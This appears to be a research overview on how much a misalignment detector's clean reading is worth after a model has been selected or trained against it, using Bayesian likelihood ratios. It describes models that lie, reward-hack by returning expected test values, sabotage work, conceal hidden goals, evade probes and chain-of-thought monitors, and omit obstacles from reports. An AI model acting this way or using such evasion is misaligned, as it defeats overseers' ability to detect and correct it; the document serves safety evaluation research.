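# How much a misalignment detector's clean reading is worth after a model has been optimized against it

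## What a detector reading is and what it means to optimize against it

A misalignment detector is any procedure that scores an AI model, or one of its responses, for signs that the model pursues something other than what its developers and users want. Misalignment includes lying to a user, cheating on a task while appearing to complete it, and working towards a hidden goal. A score below a chosen threshold is a clean reading, or pass, and a score that crosses the threshold is an alarm, or flag. A clean reading is evidence that the model is aligned, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often the detector misses misaligned models. That miss rate can change once developers have used the detector's results to shape the model.

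The definition of a detector is deliberately broad. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, counts any system that takes a model's internal state and outputs a number. He gives the impractical example of a team of researchers who pause the model at every step, study its state for a week and rate it from 0 to 10 for scheming. Most of the published evidence concerns two kinds of detector that take less work to run.

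### Activation probes and chain-of-thought monitors

A language model computes lists of numbers, called activations, at every layer for each word or word fragment (token) it processes. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes some of these numbers and returns a score for one property, such as deception. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a probe for cases like this one. An entertainment app's assistant has instructions that include an internal log showing that the app recommended age-inappropriate content to minors. The chief financial officer asks the assistant whether anything unusual has happened. One possible answer reports the incident, and another denies that there was one. The probe is a logistic regression on the model's middle-layer activations at the answer's last token. It scores each answer and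 marks it as a lie if the score is above a threshold.

In that example, a person reading the log could spot the lie. Probes are more interesting where nobody could. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) used two model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a known flaw to test detectors. Both denied having the same hidden goal, but only one was lying. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same form, yet the probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. Probes vary a good deal in quality, however. In *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025), probes on models of 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance at detecting deceptive arguments, while probes on models above 7 billion reached 70–80% accuracy and those on reasoning versions passed 90%.

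The second kind of detector works on text. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A chain-of-thought monitor is a separate model that reads this reasoning and judges whether it points to misbehaviour. Suppose a coding agent has to repair a function so that a set of tests passes. It could instead write code that returns the values the tests expect. This is an example of reward hacking, which means earning the score without doing the task. By default the plan appears in the reasoning, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) remarks in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, and the monitor flags it. The method depends on a link between what the model writes and what it does. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that training shapes the reasoning to produce well-rewarded outputs, while a monitor uses it for a different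 purpose, so nothing guarantees that the reasoning will keep the information a monitor needs.

Both kinds usually target something narrower than misalignment. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe is meant to detect statements the model believes are false, and its designers do not claim that it detects deceptive intent or statements that are true but misleading. A clean reading is therefore primarily evidence about lying, and it is evidence about alignment only to the extent that the misalignment in question would have involved a lie.

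### One response or a whole model

Published detection rates are measured over either transcripts or models. The 94% and 3% above are rates over transcripts, the share of dishonest denials that the probe flagged. For a decision about releasing a model, the relevant rate is the share of misaligned models that a test would catch. Almost nobody can measure that share directly, because it would take a large collection of models whose alignment is already known.

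To judge a model from its responses, an evaluator first has to decide what counts as a misaligned model. Cundy and Gleave call two of their trained models honest, although one lied in 8% of its sampled responses and the other in 15%. They call a third model, which lied in 93%, deceptive. An evaluator who judged any of these models by a single response would sometimes put it in the wrong class, even if the detector read that response perfectly.

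The evaluator also needs a rule for combining readings. Suppose a detector passes 90% of honest responses, and the evaluator samples 20 responses and rejects the model on any alarm. If false alarms are independent, a model that never lies passes only 12% of the time (0.9^20). The evaluator therefore has to tolerate some alarms, and the number tolerated determines how often honest models are rejected and lying models pass.

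A detector's misses tend to share a cause. If it misses a model's first lie because of something about that model, it will probably miss the twentieth too, so twenty clean readings provide little more information than one. A detector also can't flag a lie that the test questions never provoke.

### Likelihood ratios and bits

Let *a* be the probability that an aligned model gets a clean reading, and *b* the probability that a misaligned model gets one, which is the miss rate. Papers on detectors mostly report flag rates instead. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of misaligned cases that the detector flags, 1 − *b*. The false positive rate is the share of aligned cases that it flags, 1 − *a*. The same definitions work for responses, with honest and dishonest responses in place of aligned and misaligned models.

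Matt MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, gives an example with convenient numbers. A developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, and a random idea from the list works 10% of the time. That 10% is the base rate: the probability that the training procedure yields an aligned model, before anyone takes a reading. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail, so *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1. Among 1,000 models trained this way, the expected counts are these:

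| | Clean reading | Alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Misaligned | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Of the 180 models that pass, half are aligned. A pass has raised the probability of alignment from 10% to 50%.

The same calculation is shorter in odds. The prior odds of alignment are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio of a clean reading is the probability of that reading from an aligned model divided by its probability from a misaligned one, *a*/*b*, which here is 9. Bayes' rule then reads:

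posterior odds = prior odds × *a*/*b* = 1/9 × 9 = 1, or even odds.

Evidence in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so each bit doubles the odds of alignment. A pass on this test is worth log₂ 9, about 3.17 bits. Bits add, so a pass on a second test with the same rates and independent errors would bring the total to 6.34 bits, the odds to 9 to 1 and the probability to 90%. An alarm also has a likelihood ratio, (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*), which is 1/9 here, or −3.17 bits. This symmetry comes from the numbers chosen, and most real detectors lack it. MacDermott also considers a much worse case, in which only 1% of models are aligned and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass. A pass is then worth one bit and raises the probability of alignment to about 2%.

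Both *a* and *b* depend on the chosen threshold. By moving the threshold of a single probe, Cundy and Gleave could raise its false positive rate from 0 to 25% and its true positive rate from about 35% to 99.8%. Many papers summarize a detector by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it does not give the likelihood ratio of a pass at the threshold in use.

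### What happens when a detector is used in training

Optimization pressure is any influence of the detector's results on which model the developers end up with. It can act through training, where the results enter the reward or the training labels, or through human choices, as when a team discards a model that fails. These two routes differ greatly in how they affect what a later pass is worth. Cundy and Gleave's experiment is a clear example of the training route. They assumed that human labellers prefer a pleasing lie to the truth unless the detector exposes the lie. The reward was therefore highest for a lie that the detector missed (2), followed by a truthful answer (1) and a lie that it caught (−1).

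The first of three possible outcomes is that the model may become aligned. When Cundy and Gleave trained a model with a detector that caught 95% of lies, the resulting model lied in 8% of its responses. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a similar outcome with a different method, repeatedly refitting the probes during training. On a test that pressures a model to contradict its own stated beliefs, the honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the design of the probe.

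The model may instead stay misaligned and stop triggering the detector, which is evasion. With a detector that caught only 57% of lies, the same reward scheme produced the model that lied in 93% of its responses, and almost all of those responses scored below the threshold used in training. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, training against fixed probes drove the probe penalty to zero, but a separate judge still rated the answers to harmful requests above 0.40 out of 1.

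The remaining possibility is that little changes, because the pressure was too weak or indirect to alter the behaviour or how visible it is to the detector. Cundy and Gleave came close to this when they trained on a fixed set of answer pairs instead of answers the model generated as it learned. The share of lies rose only gradually as the detector got worse, roughly in step with how often lies were labelled as the better answer, and the model's responses still got noticeably raised detector scores. In such a case, the detector's miss rate from before training remains a fair guide.

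All of these models had at most 14 billion parameters, and in the lie-detector experiments the researchers built the incentive to lie into the rewards. The results show that each outcome can occur, but they are much weaker evidence of how often each would occur in the training of a frontier model. Cundy and Gleave leave open whether larger models would be more or less likely to evade the detector.

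An aligned model and a misaligned model that evades the detector both produce a clean reading, so the reading cannot distinguish the first outcome from the second. If every misaligned model evades the detector after training, then *b* is 1, *a* is close to 1, and the likelihood ratio of a pass is about 1, so a pass provides about zero bits of evidence. The researchers could tell the outcomes apart only because they had a separate measure of the truth, such as a judge with access to the facts of each case.

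Anwar and colleagues provide a nearly pure example at the level of responses. They trained a coding model to pass the visible tests while evading a chain-of-thought monitor, and used a second set of tests, hidden from the model, to identify the hacks. The monitor flagged 1.4% of the hacks and 2.9% of the other responses, so *a* is 0.971, *b* is 0.986, and a clean reading is worth −0.02 bits. Overall, 86.3% of the model's responses were hacks, and a clean reading raises the probability of a hack to about 86.5%. The researchers chose this version of the model for its concealment, so the result is extreme rather than typical. The monitor itself still worked. After they retrained the model to write more informative reasoning, the same monitor caught 37.4% of the hacks, with false alarms on 3.9% of the other responses. The miss rate depends on both the detector and the model, so a figure measured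 on one model may not hold for another that was trained differently.

Scores below the detector's threshold can still carry a little information. Many of the undetected lies in the 93% case scored well above honest answers, and Cundy and Gleave note that a lower threshold would have caught them but raised more false alarms. Someone who is told only "pass" doesn't get that information.

### Where the worry comes from

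Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the argument in 2022, before the experiments, as item 27 of *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will be lethal. He wrote that optimizing against a detector of unaligned thoughts optimizes partly for more aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. He concluded that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He did not estimate in that item how large either part is.

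Mowshowitz turned the argument into a rule in March 2025. Developers may train on a model's output, he argued, but never on the method that produced it or on what their technique for inspecting that method finds, because that technique is how they learn that the model is misbehaving. He was responding to work at OpenAI by Bowen Baker and colleagues, who had included a chain-of-thought monitor in a coding agent's reward. Light training of this kind made the agent more capable without making it cheat more, but with further training it cheated in ways the monitor did not flag. Mowshowitz argues that giving up the hack is an easier solution to find than fooling the monitor, so the agent learns to do the first under light pressure and the second under heavy pressure.

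Byrnes accepts the rule for straightforward training of language models. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* presents its results as evidence against a categorical ban. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) argues for training on some detectors and reserving others for evaluation, where they are worth more. They disagree about what developers should do before they train.

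Someone who already has a model and a passing result faces a different question: if a pass was worth 3.17 bits before the detector's results began to influence the model, how many of those bits are left? Mowshowitz counts any use of a monitor's findings that affects any language model as pressure, and he admits that avoiding all of it is extremely hard, so most real readings will come after some pressure. He also says the damage depends on the amount.

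## What a clean reading is worth before any pressure

To know how much weaker a clean reading has become as evidence, an evaluator first needs to know how strong it was before optimization. That depends on two pass rates, *a* for aligned models and *b* for misaligned ones, measured on models that nobody trained or selected using the detector.

A pass multiplies the odds of alignment by *a*/*b* whatever the base rate, so two people who disagree about the base rate can still agree on how much evidence a pass provides. In MacDermott's example, *a* was 0.9 and *b* was 0.1, so the ratio was 9, or 3.17 bits, and a pass raised the probability of alignment from 10% to 50%. With the same ratio, a pass would raise a probability of 50% to 90%, and a probability of 90% to 98.8%.

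The value of a clean reading depends much more on *b* than on *a*. Since *a* cannot exceed 1, eliminating every false alarm would only raise the ratio from 9 to 10, a gain of 0.15 bits, while halving *b* adds a full bit. A detector that wrongly flags 40% of aligned models is inconvenient, but if it misses only 1% of misaligned ones, a clean reading from it is worth 5.9 bits.

### No alarm in *n* trials

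Most evaluations consist of many trials, and the result that developers like to report is that none of them went wrong. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out what such a result is worth. Her subject is harmful outputs in safety tests, but the same algebra covers detector alarms. Let *q*₁ be the probability that one trial raises an alarm if the model is misaligned, and *q*₀ the probability if it is acceptable. If the trials are independent, a misaligned model gets through all *n* of them with probability (1 − *q*₁)ⁿ and an acceptable one with probability (1 − *q*₀)ⁿ. These are *b* and *a* for the evaluation as a whole, so

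*a*/*b* = [(1 − *q*₀)/(1 − *q*₁)]ⁿ.

Kaur puts the riskier hypothesis in the numerator, so her ratio for a clean result is less than 1. The expression above is the reciprocal of hers, and its base-2 logarithm is *n* × κ bits, where κ = log₂[(1 − *q*₀)/(1 − *q*₁)] is what she calls the per-trial discrimination. She reports κ as an absolute value, so her figures in bits need no conversion.

Kaur mainly compares a fixed list of prompts with a campaign in which an expert adapts each attempt to the last. The list has 520 prompts and is used to distinguish a model that produces harm once in 1,000 responses from one that does so once in 2,000. The riskier model produces no harmful output on the whole list 59% of the time, and the safer one 77% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.3 (0.77 in Kaur's version, which puts the riskier model in the numerator), or 0.375 bits. A single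 expert campaign succeeds against 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones, so a failed campaign provides 3.17 bits. The fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence.

| Evaluation | Trials | *q*₁ | *q*₀ | *a* | *b* | Bits in a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt list | 520 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.375 |
| Prompt list | 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 72.2 |
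| Discriminating campaign | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.17 |
| Undiscriminating campaign | 5 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.00008 | 0.00001 | 2.92 |

The columns for *a* and *b* show how unlikely a clean reading is even from the safer model, which the bits alone do not show. In 100,000 prompts that model would produce about 50 harmful outputs, so it would practically never give the clean reading worth 72 bits. Such a reading would be reason to suspect a fault in the test, or a model safer than either hypothesis allows. The undiscriminating campaign has the same problem, since an acceptable model would pass all five runs only about once in 13,000 attempts.

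Kaur describes the mathematics as elementary, a special case of a 1983 statistical bound on zero counts. She chose the campaign rates for illustration and did not estimate them from any real procedure. She also warns that the easiest way to misuse the formula is to count each probe as a separate trial. A campaign of a hundred probes, each building on the last, is one trial, and a second trial requires starting from scratch with a different operator or random seed.

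The number of bits an evaluator needs depends on the stakes. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The regulator should wait until the odds that the model is safe reach 100 to 1, which takes 6.6 bits. Two independent runs of the discriminating campaign provide slightly less than that, and three are enough.

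For a detector that reads responses, *q*₁ depends on both how well the detector works and how often the misaligned model misbehaves during the test. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a probe that flagged 94% of dishonest denials and 3% of honest ones. If a misaligned model is certain to lie in reply to the question, a clean response is worth log₂(0.97/0.06), or 4.0 bits. If it lies in reply to only 1% of questions, its alarm rate is 0.01 × 0.94 + 0.99 × 0.03, or about 3.9%, compared with 3% for an honest model, and a clean response is worth 0.014 bits. Reaching 3.17 bits would then take about 230 clean responses in a row, and an honest model would produce such a run less than once in a thousand attempts. Finding questions that provoke the lie therefore helps far more than asking more questions like the existing ones.

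### Prompts that resemble one another

Test prompts are rarely independent, because their writers use a limited number of templates and paraphrases, and a model tends to respond similarly to prompts from the same family. The standard correction divides the number of prompts, *n*, by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average family size and ρ is the correlation between responses within a family. In one of Kaur's examples, families of 25 prompts with a correlation of 0.1 give a divisor of 3.4. The 520 prompts then count as about 153 independent ones, and the value of a clean reading falls from 0.375 bits to roughly 0.11. She calls this a first-order approximation and prefers to model the correlation directly, but both methods lower the value of a clean reading.

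A cause of misses that affects every response from a model reduces the value of clean responses more than any template does. At 4.0 bits each, twenty independent clean responses from the probe above would add up to 80 bits, which nobody should believe. If the detector is blind to 5% of misaligned models, *b* for the whole evaluation can't fall below 0.05, and no number of clean responses is worth more than log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits. Testing the detector on more misaligned models might reveal that blind spot, but testing it on more responses from the same misaligned model does not.

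### Controls for both rates

Measuring *b* requires a positive control, a model that the evaluator already knows to be misaligned, and measuring *a* requires one known to be acceptable. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build misaligned reference models, but almost none report how often their tests catch them, and without that rate a clean result cannot be weighed at all. She considers *a* harder to measure because the reference model must really be acceptable. Where *a* can't be estimated, an upper bound on false alarms gives a cautious figure for the evidence. An error in *a* also matters less here. If *a* is 0.8 instead of 0.9, the evidence from a pass falls by 0.17 bits, whereas a *b* of 0.2 instead of 0.1 reduces it by a whole bit.

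*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives a small example of both controls at the level of responses. Its judge grades responses for alignment from 0 to 100, and it gave a misaligned reference answer 0 and an aligned one 95. The researchers also required the judge to find misalignment in at least 15% of the responses from a published misaligned model before they would use it to measure a reduction. The judge then graded 400 responses from the model before fine-tuning and marked none as misaligned. If those responses are independent, the false alarm rate on such responses is below 0.75% with 95% confidence.

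Controls are scarcer for audits of whole models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two benign versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts across the five. A human auditor, who did not know which model was which, then had two hours to classify the models and got all five right. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. Working alone, the automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because its summaries of thousands of transcripts left out the incriminating ones.

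Zero misses in three models is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate as high as 63%, so the sample is too small to support *b* = 0 and the infinite likelihood ratio that would follow. Laplace's rule, a common remedy for small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count. This gives *b* = 1/5 and *a* = 3/4, so a pass from the human and the agent together is worth about 1.9 bits. A pass from the agent alone would be worth 0.3 bits if the agent passed both benign models. To claim a miss rate below 10% with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs to test at least 29 independent misaligned models and catch every one.

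Treutlein and colleagues stress that the saboteurs were also easy targets, because they had not been trained to hide what they were doing or to recognize an audit. The choice of positive control can make *b* look much better than it should. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviours, notes that a model that freely confesses is trivial to detect and a poor stand-in for concealed misalignment. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent examined 163 medical models with planted biases. Its success without access to the models' internals correlated closely with how openly each model mentioned the bias in its reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.79). A miss rate from such a test therefore depends on how the model organism was built as well as on the detection method.

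Activation probes are just as sensitive to the choice. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) ran one standard probe on ten sets of honest and deceptive responses from the same 9-billion-parameter model. Its AUROC was 0.984 on a set in which the prompt explicitly told the model to lie, and 0.374 on a set in which the model lied under pressure from its assigned role. A value below 0.5 means the probe tended to score honest answers as more suspicious than deceptive ones, so at some thresholds a pass would be slight evidence of lying. The probe's average AUROC over the ten sets was 0.689. When the researchers trained a separate probe on part of each set and tested it on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. An evaluator who measures *b* on the kind of example used to train the detector will therefore learn little about other kinds. Natarajan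 and colleagues advise developers to decide which kind of deception worries them and to test on that.

### Whether the labels are right

That advice assumes that somebody can supply examples of the worrying sort. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody currently can. They are concerned with strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome. Testing a detector for this requires examples that can be confidently labeled deceptive or honest, and they find that the existing collections fall short for three reasons. If they are right, a carefully measured *b* may be the miss rate for something other than strategic deception.

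Their first problem is that behaviour can mislead without being strategic. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, without any idea that the whining makes its owner believe it needs to go out. A poker player bluffs because of what he expects his opponent to believe. A language model fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice seems more like the dog. Telling the two apart requires varying the circumstances to see whether the behaviour changes as a strategy would, for instance whether the dog gives up when its owner is plainly sceptical. The two kinds of deception may have little in common inside a model. A detector could catch all the strategic deception and miss all the reflexive kind, or the reverse, so a miss rate measured on reflexive deception could be too high or too low for strategic deception.

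The second is role-play. Researchers often obtain lies by putting a model in a fictional situation. One prompt in MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility under the White House, and the President asks it about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a false assurance, along with stage directions about its posture and adrenaline. MASK counts this as dishonest, but an author who writes a liar's dialogue is not deceiving the reader. Smith and colleagues asked several models whether such prompts resembled real use, and most rated the bulk of MASK far less plausible than prompts from actual users. They admit that the question itself may have suggested a test. If role-play isn't deception, its effect on *b* depends on the detector. Natarajan and colleagues' standard probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction,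 and a probe that responds to fiction would score well on fictional lies whether or not it could detect real ones.

The third problem is that a prompt meant to make a model lie may instead change what it believes. Researchers usually label lies by asking a model something in a neutral setting, asking again under a prompt that encourages lying, and counting any contradiction as a lie. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim, although it abandoned its MASK characters almost at once when they told it to stop role-playing. They conclude that the prompt probably changed which model Gemini believed it was. A lie detector that does not flag Gemini's claim to be Qwen may therefore be correct, but the labels would count its result as a miss.

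Smith and colleagues largely gave up their initial hope that model organisms would let researchers decide what a model believes and conceals. Ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does, so training it to lie may produce only more automatic responses. Researchers can also train the model on invented documents that describe a world in which some claim is true. The model only sometimes comes to believe the claim, and checking whether it does takes the same uncertain methods as with any other model. Concealment makes this harder, because a model that confesses when asked is too easy a test, but if it is trained never to confess, its answers no longer show that it holds the belief. Smith and colleagues see most promise in beliefs that affect behaviour elsewhere, such as a belief about the user's gender.

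Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built 13 model organisms along these lines at the UK's AI Security Institute, after a survey of seven older families found little evidence that those models believed the opposite of what they said. One of the new organisms assumes every user is a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it uses feminine forms and cites the user's sex in its reasoning as the basis for doing so. When asked directly, it denies having any information about the user's sex.

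The detectors' median balanced accuracy on ordinary prompted lies was between 0.81 and 0.85. Balanced accuracy is the average of *a* and 1 − *b*, so if the error rates are equal, a pass is worth 2.1 to 2.5 bits. On the 13 organisms, the three detectors that did not read the reasoning fell to 0.65, 0.52 and 0.50. With equal error rates, a pass at 0.65 is worth 0.9 bits. At 0.50, *a* equals *b* and a pass is worth nothing. No one had trained these models against the detectors. A developer who took the baseline from prompted lies and later measured a trained model could easily blame optimization pressure for a loss that existed before any was applied.

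A judge that read the chain of thought did much better, at 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues attribute part of that result to having kept only organisms whose beliefs were legible in the reasoning. Proving that a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build test cases whose lies some method can detect. A *b* measured on those cases will tend to be too low for lies that nobody can yet verify. Research on human lying has a similar problem. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026) found that only 36 of the reports it reviewed, about 12%, used clear and verifiable ground truth.

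A baseline can also be wrong because of a coding problem. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a deception probe caught at least 96% of lies at a false alarm rate of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the experiments, they found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of lies at the same false alarm rate, so a clean reading provides 1.9 bits of evidence instead of 4.6.

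### What a baseline can still claim

Smith and colleagues accept that a detector developed on simple lies may well generalize to strategic deception, but nobody can yet test whether it does. They think people will need evidence that it generalizes before they take costly steps, such as halting a deployment, based on its output. They regard the problem as difficult but not hopeless, and they are more optimistic about detecting behaviour such as reward hacking in realistic tasks. A second set of tests can often show whether a coding agent solved the problem or only appeared to. A baseline for that kind of cheating therefore rests on labels that anyone can check, although these labels don't establish the agent's motives.

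An evaluator can claim that a pass was worth 3.17 bits only for a stated set of misaligned models, questions and threshold, and can report how many models were in the set. Applying that figure to the misalignment the evaluator actually fears requires a judgement about how well those models represent it. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that the real problem is of a kind the detector does not respond to at all, so that a model with that problem passes 90% of the time, as often as an aligned one. The overall miss rate becomes 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34, and the pass is worth log₂(0.9/0.34), or 1.4 bits. The 30% is a guess, but using the 3.17-bit figure assumes that there is no chance of such a problem.

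Measuring a loss is less demanding. If an evaluator uses the same kind of model organism, the same questions and the same threshold before and after training, the fall in bits shows how training affected the detector's performance on that kind of misalignment, even if the organisms represent strategic deception badly. The baseline must be well above zero bits, because a clean reading from a detector that starts at 0.50 balanced accuracy already provides no evidence.

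## Updating on a pass after selection and after training

A developer with a misalignment detector can use it to reject models that fail, or can train models to pass it. In MacDermott's example, 10% of models are aligned and the test classifies 90% of models correctly. A developer who discards each model that fails and tries again ends up with a model that has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer builds the test into training and the test is easy to evade, MacDermott puts the chance at about 10%, the same as before testing. The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, but the 10% is a judgement about how training would go.

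### Discarding the models that fail

When the developer uses the test only for selection, they don't run it until a model has finished training. If the model fails, they discard it, pick another idea at random and train a new model from scratch, repeating this until one passes.

Each attempt has a 9% chance of producing an aligned model that passes, the same chance of producing a misaligned one that passes and an 82% chance of producing a failure. The first pass may come immediately or after any number of failures, so the probability that it belongs to an aligned model is

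0.09 × (1 + 0.82 + 0.82² + …) = 0.09/0.18 = 0.5.

The developer needs 5.6 attempts on average, but the extra attempts do not change the mix of models that pass. The developer uses the test results only to choose which finished models to keep, so a misaligned model on the sixth attempt is as likely to fail as one on the first, and *b* stays at 0.1.

MacDermott illustrates the difference between selecting and training with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops passers-by and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first person who manages it does speak French. Bob advertises the sentence and the prize on a poster, so the first passer-by looks up the translation if they need to, and is no more likely to speak French than anyone else on the street.

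Restarting is expensive, however. A reply to MacDermott's post, also from 2025, describes a hypothetical organization whose training runs cost $10 billion each and which will discard only a few of them. With money for three runs, the developer in the example has a 45% chance of getting a pass (1 − 0.82³). If all three models fail and the developer releases the last one anyway, that model has about a 1% chance of being aligned. Overall, the developer releases an aligned model 23% of the time. Someone who knows only that the developer released a model should therefore use 23%, rather than the 50% that applies when they know the model passed.

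Selection with weak detectors takes many more training runs. In MacDermott's pessimistic case, a pass raises the probability of alignment from 1% to 2%. Passing seven such detectors with independent errors would raise it to 56%. But if an aligned model passes each detector with probability 0.9 and a misaligned model with probability 0.45, fewer than one model in 100 passes all seven, so the developer would need about 118 training runs to find one that does.

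MacDermott concedes that in real validation, developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next, and usually look for the highest score instead of accepting the first one above a threshold. He still thinks the process involves a lot of trial and error, and that overfitting to a validation set is in practice a much smaller problem than overfitting to training data. The damage depends on how far the results narrowed the choice of model, measured in bits of selection.

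The calculation also applies only to discarding whole models. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* lists a similar-looking technique, in which a classifier marks individual responses as reward hacks and the developer leaves them out of the training data. The model then learns from the remaining responses, including any hacks the classifier missed, so the classifier's results shape the model. The post also cites a more thorough version by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who trained one model without safeguards, removed the reward hacks from its output and trained a second model on the rest. The second model still hacked its rewards and showed signs of misalignment.

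### When all the attempts share a fate

The 50% figure assumes that each idea has an independent 10% chance of working. A commenter on MacDermott's post doubted this, arguing that there is a decent chance that alignment is easy and many ideas will work, and a decent chance that it is hard and almost none will. In a later comment, someone added that successive runs may differ in only a few settings, and that the ideas come from one community with the same data and the same gaps in its understanding. Every recorded failure should therefore lower the estimate for later attempts.

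In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does, while the test's errors remain independent. Suppose the developer gets one failure and then one pass. The probability of that sequence is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 if the ideas work and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if they don't. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the probability of alignment is still 10%. Each further failure divides the odds of alignment by nine.

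Real training programmes probably fall between this and full independence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that half the ideas work and an 80% chance that none do. The average success rate is still 10%, but earlier failures now count against a passing model, as the middle column shows.

| Failures before the pass | Independent ideas | Partly shared fate | Fully shared fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
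| 1 | 50% | 37% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 50% | 5.6% | 0.002% |

Readers need to know how many models the developer discarded before they can use these figures. If either all of the developer's ideas work or none do, and the developer keeps trying until a model passes, a pass will come eventually in both cases. Learning only that a model passed then provides zero bits of evidence. A fixed limit on the number of attempts restores some of the value. If the developer would have stopped after five, a pass would have been almost certain with ideas that work and 41% likely with ideas that don't. Learning that a model passed then provides 1.3 bits and raises the probability from 10% to 21%.

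Another participant in the discussion agreed that selection helps only if some ideas work and others don't. But they doubted that every idea would work, even if alignment is easy, so they thought testing would still be useful.

The reply to MacDermott says repeated attempts are better used to learn which ideas are bad and drop them. Suppose one idea works in half its runs and another never works. About 50% of the models from the good idea will pass, compared with 10% of those from the bad one, and ten runs of each would usually be enough to tell them apart. A passing model from the good idea is 90% likely to be aligned, while one from the bad idea is certainly misaligned. A developer who pooled the results would give either model a 75% chance of being aligned. This method works only if *b* is the same for every idea. If an idea tends to produce misaligned models that the detector misses,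 it will also have a high pass rate, and a developer who picks ideas by pass rate will favour it.

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not good enough at staying within its authorized scope or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Nearly two months later, the company launched its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). OpenAI's safety document for the new model, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that the model performed about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

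The figures in the table do not apply directly, because a release is not the same as a pass on a single test. The two versions are also closely related, so treating them as independent draws would be hard to defend. To discount for the earlier rejection, an outsider would need to know whether OpenAI started again or continued from the rejected model, and whether the failed evaluations influenced the later training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* similarly argues that the chance of success of any second attempt depends on how far back the developer goes and how much they learned from the failure.

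### Putting the test into the loss

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps. At each step, gradient descent moves the weights in a direction that reduces the loss, a measure of how badly the model is doing. In the training version of MacDermott's example, the developer adds a penalty to the loss whenever the model fails the misalignment test.

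MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to circumvent, meaning that any misaligned model that fails it is very close in weight space to a misaligned model that passes. He expects gradient descent to make that small change, so that a model that would have been detectably misaligned becomes undetectably misaligned. He makes the same assumption about aligned models that fail. The pass rates *a* and *b* then both rise to 1, the base rate stays at 10%, and a pass leaves the probability of alignment at 10%. He acknowledges that this is not quite a mathematical question, because nobody can be sure how the penalty would affect the path of training.

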